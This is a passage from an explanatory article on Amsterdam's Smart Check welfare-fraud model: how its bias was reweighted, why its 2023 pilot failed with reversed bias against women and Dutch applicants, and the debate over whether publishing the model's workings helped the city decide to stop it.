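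Because the system was open, outsiders could see this choice and dispute it, but the measures still conflicted. The 47% and 60% figures could also be wrong, since the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The developers reduced the bias by changing the weight given to each past case. Among people investigators had judged worth investigating, for instance, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city hadn't tested for that.

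### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and investigators followed up on the ones it flagged. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A cut-off of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, even with the code, the training history and the results available. Some of it could be chance, because the pilot was small.

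The comparison with caseworkers is also less certain than it sounds. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, nobody knows which of the same applicants caseworkers would have flagged.

Being able to read the model didn't help anyone foresee that the pilot would go badly. People could see how each of the 15 facts changed a score, but not which of next month's applicants the model would wrongly flag. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, makes a similar point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*: "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred".

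In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What openness achieved in Amsterdam

The project's defenders can argue that openness worked as intended. The city tested the model, found that it failed and stopped within months, whereas Robodebt lasted more than four years and affected hundreds of thousands of people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, says the city wanted to find out whether the model would work and was never committed to continuing regardless of the result.

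Openness also exposed the bias against parents, which the city hadn't looked for. When Lighthouse asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real records, and these revealed the bias (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). The city's own tests had already shown that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, which few welfare offices would have checked.

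But the decisive evidence came from the pilot's results. If Smart Check had been a black box, the same bias tests would have shown the same failure. That supports people who prefer testing results to asking for reasons, although a secret model would have been much harder for outsiders to test. Publishing claims about the model was less useful. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register was written before the results were in. It marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than a staff member at choosing cases.

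Openness may have mattered most in the decision to stop. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. De Koning and some colleagues wanted another 12 months to improve it. If no one else had seen the results, the city might have carried on.

Critics think the city should have stopped much earlier. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks it is illegitimate to judge people on predictions of behaviour that nobody can really predict. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council says a discriminatory system was exactly what her group had feared. The council had explained its concerns more than a year before the pilot, but it had no power to stop the project.

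Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is also uneasy, but because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own tests had found to be biased. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times, so applicants still can't tell whether they are better off without the model.
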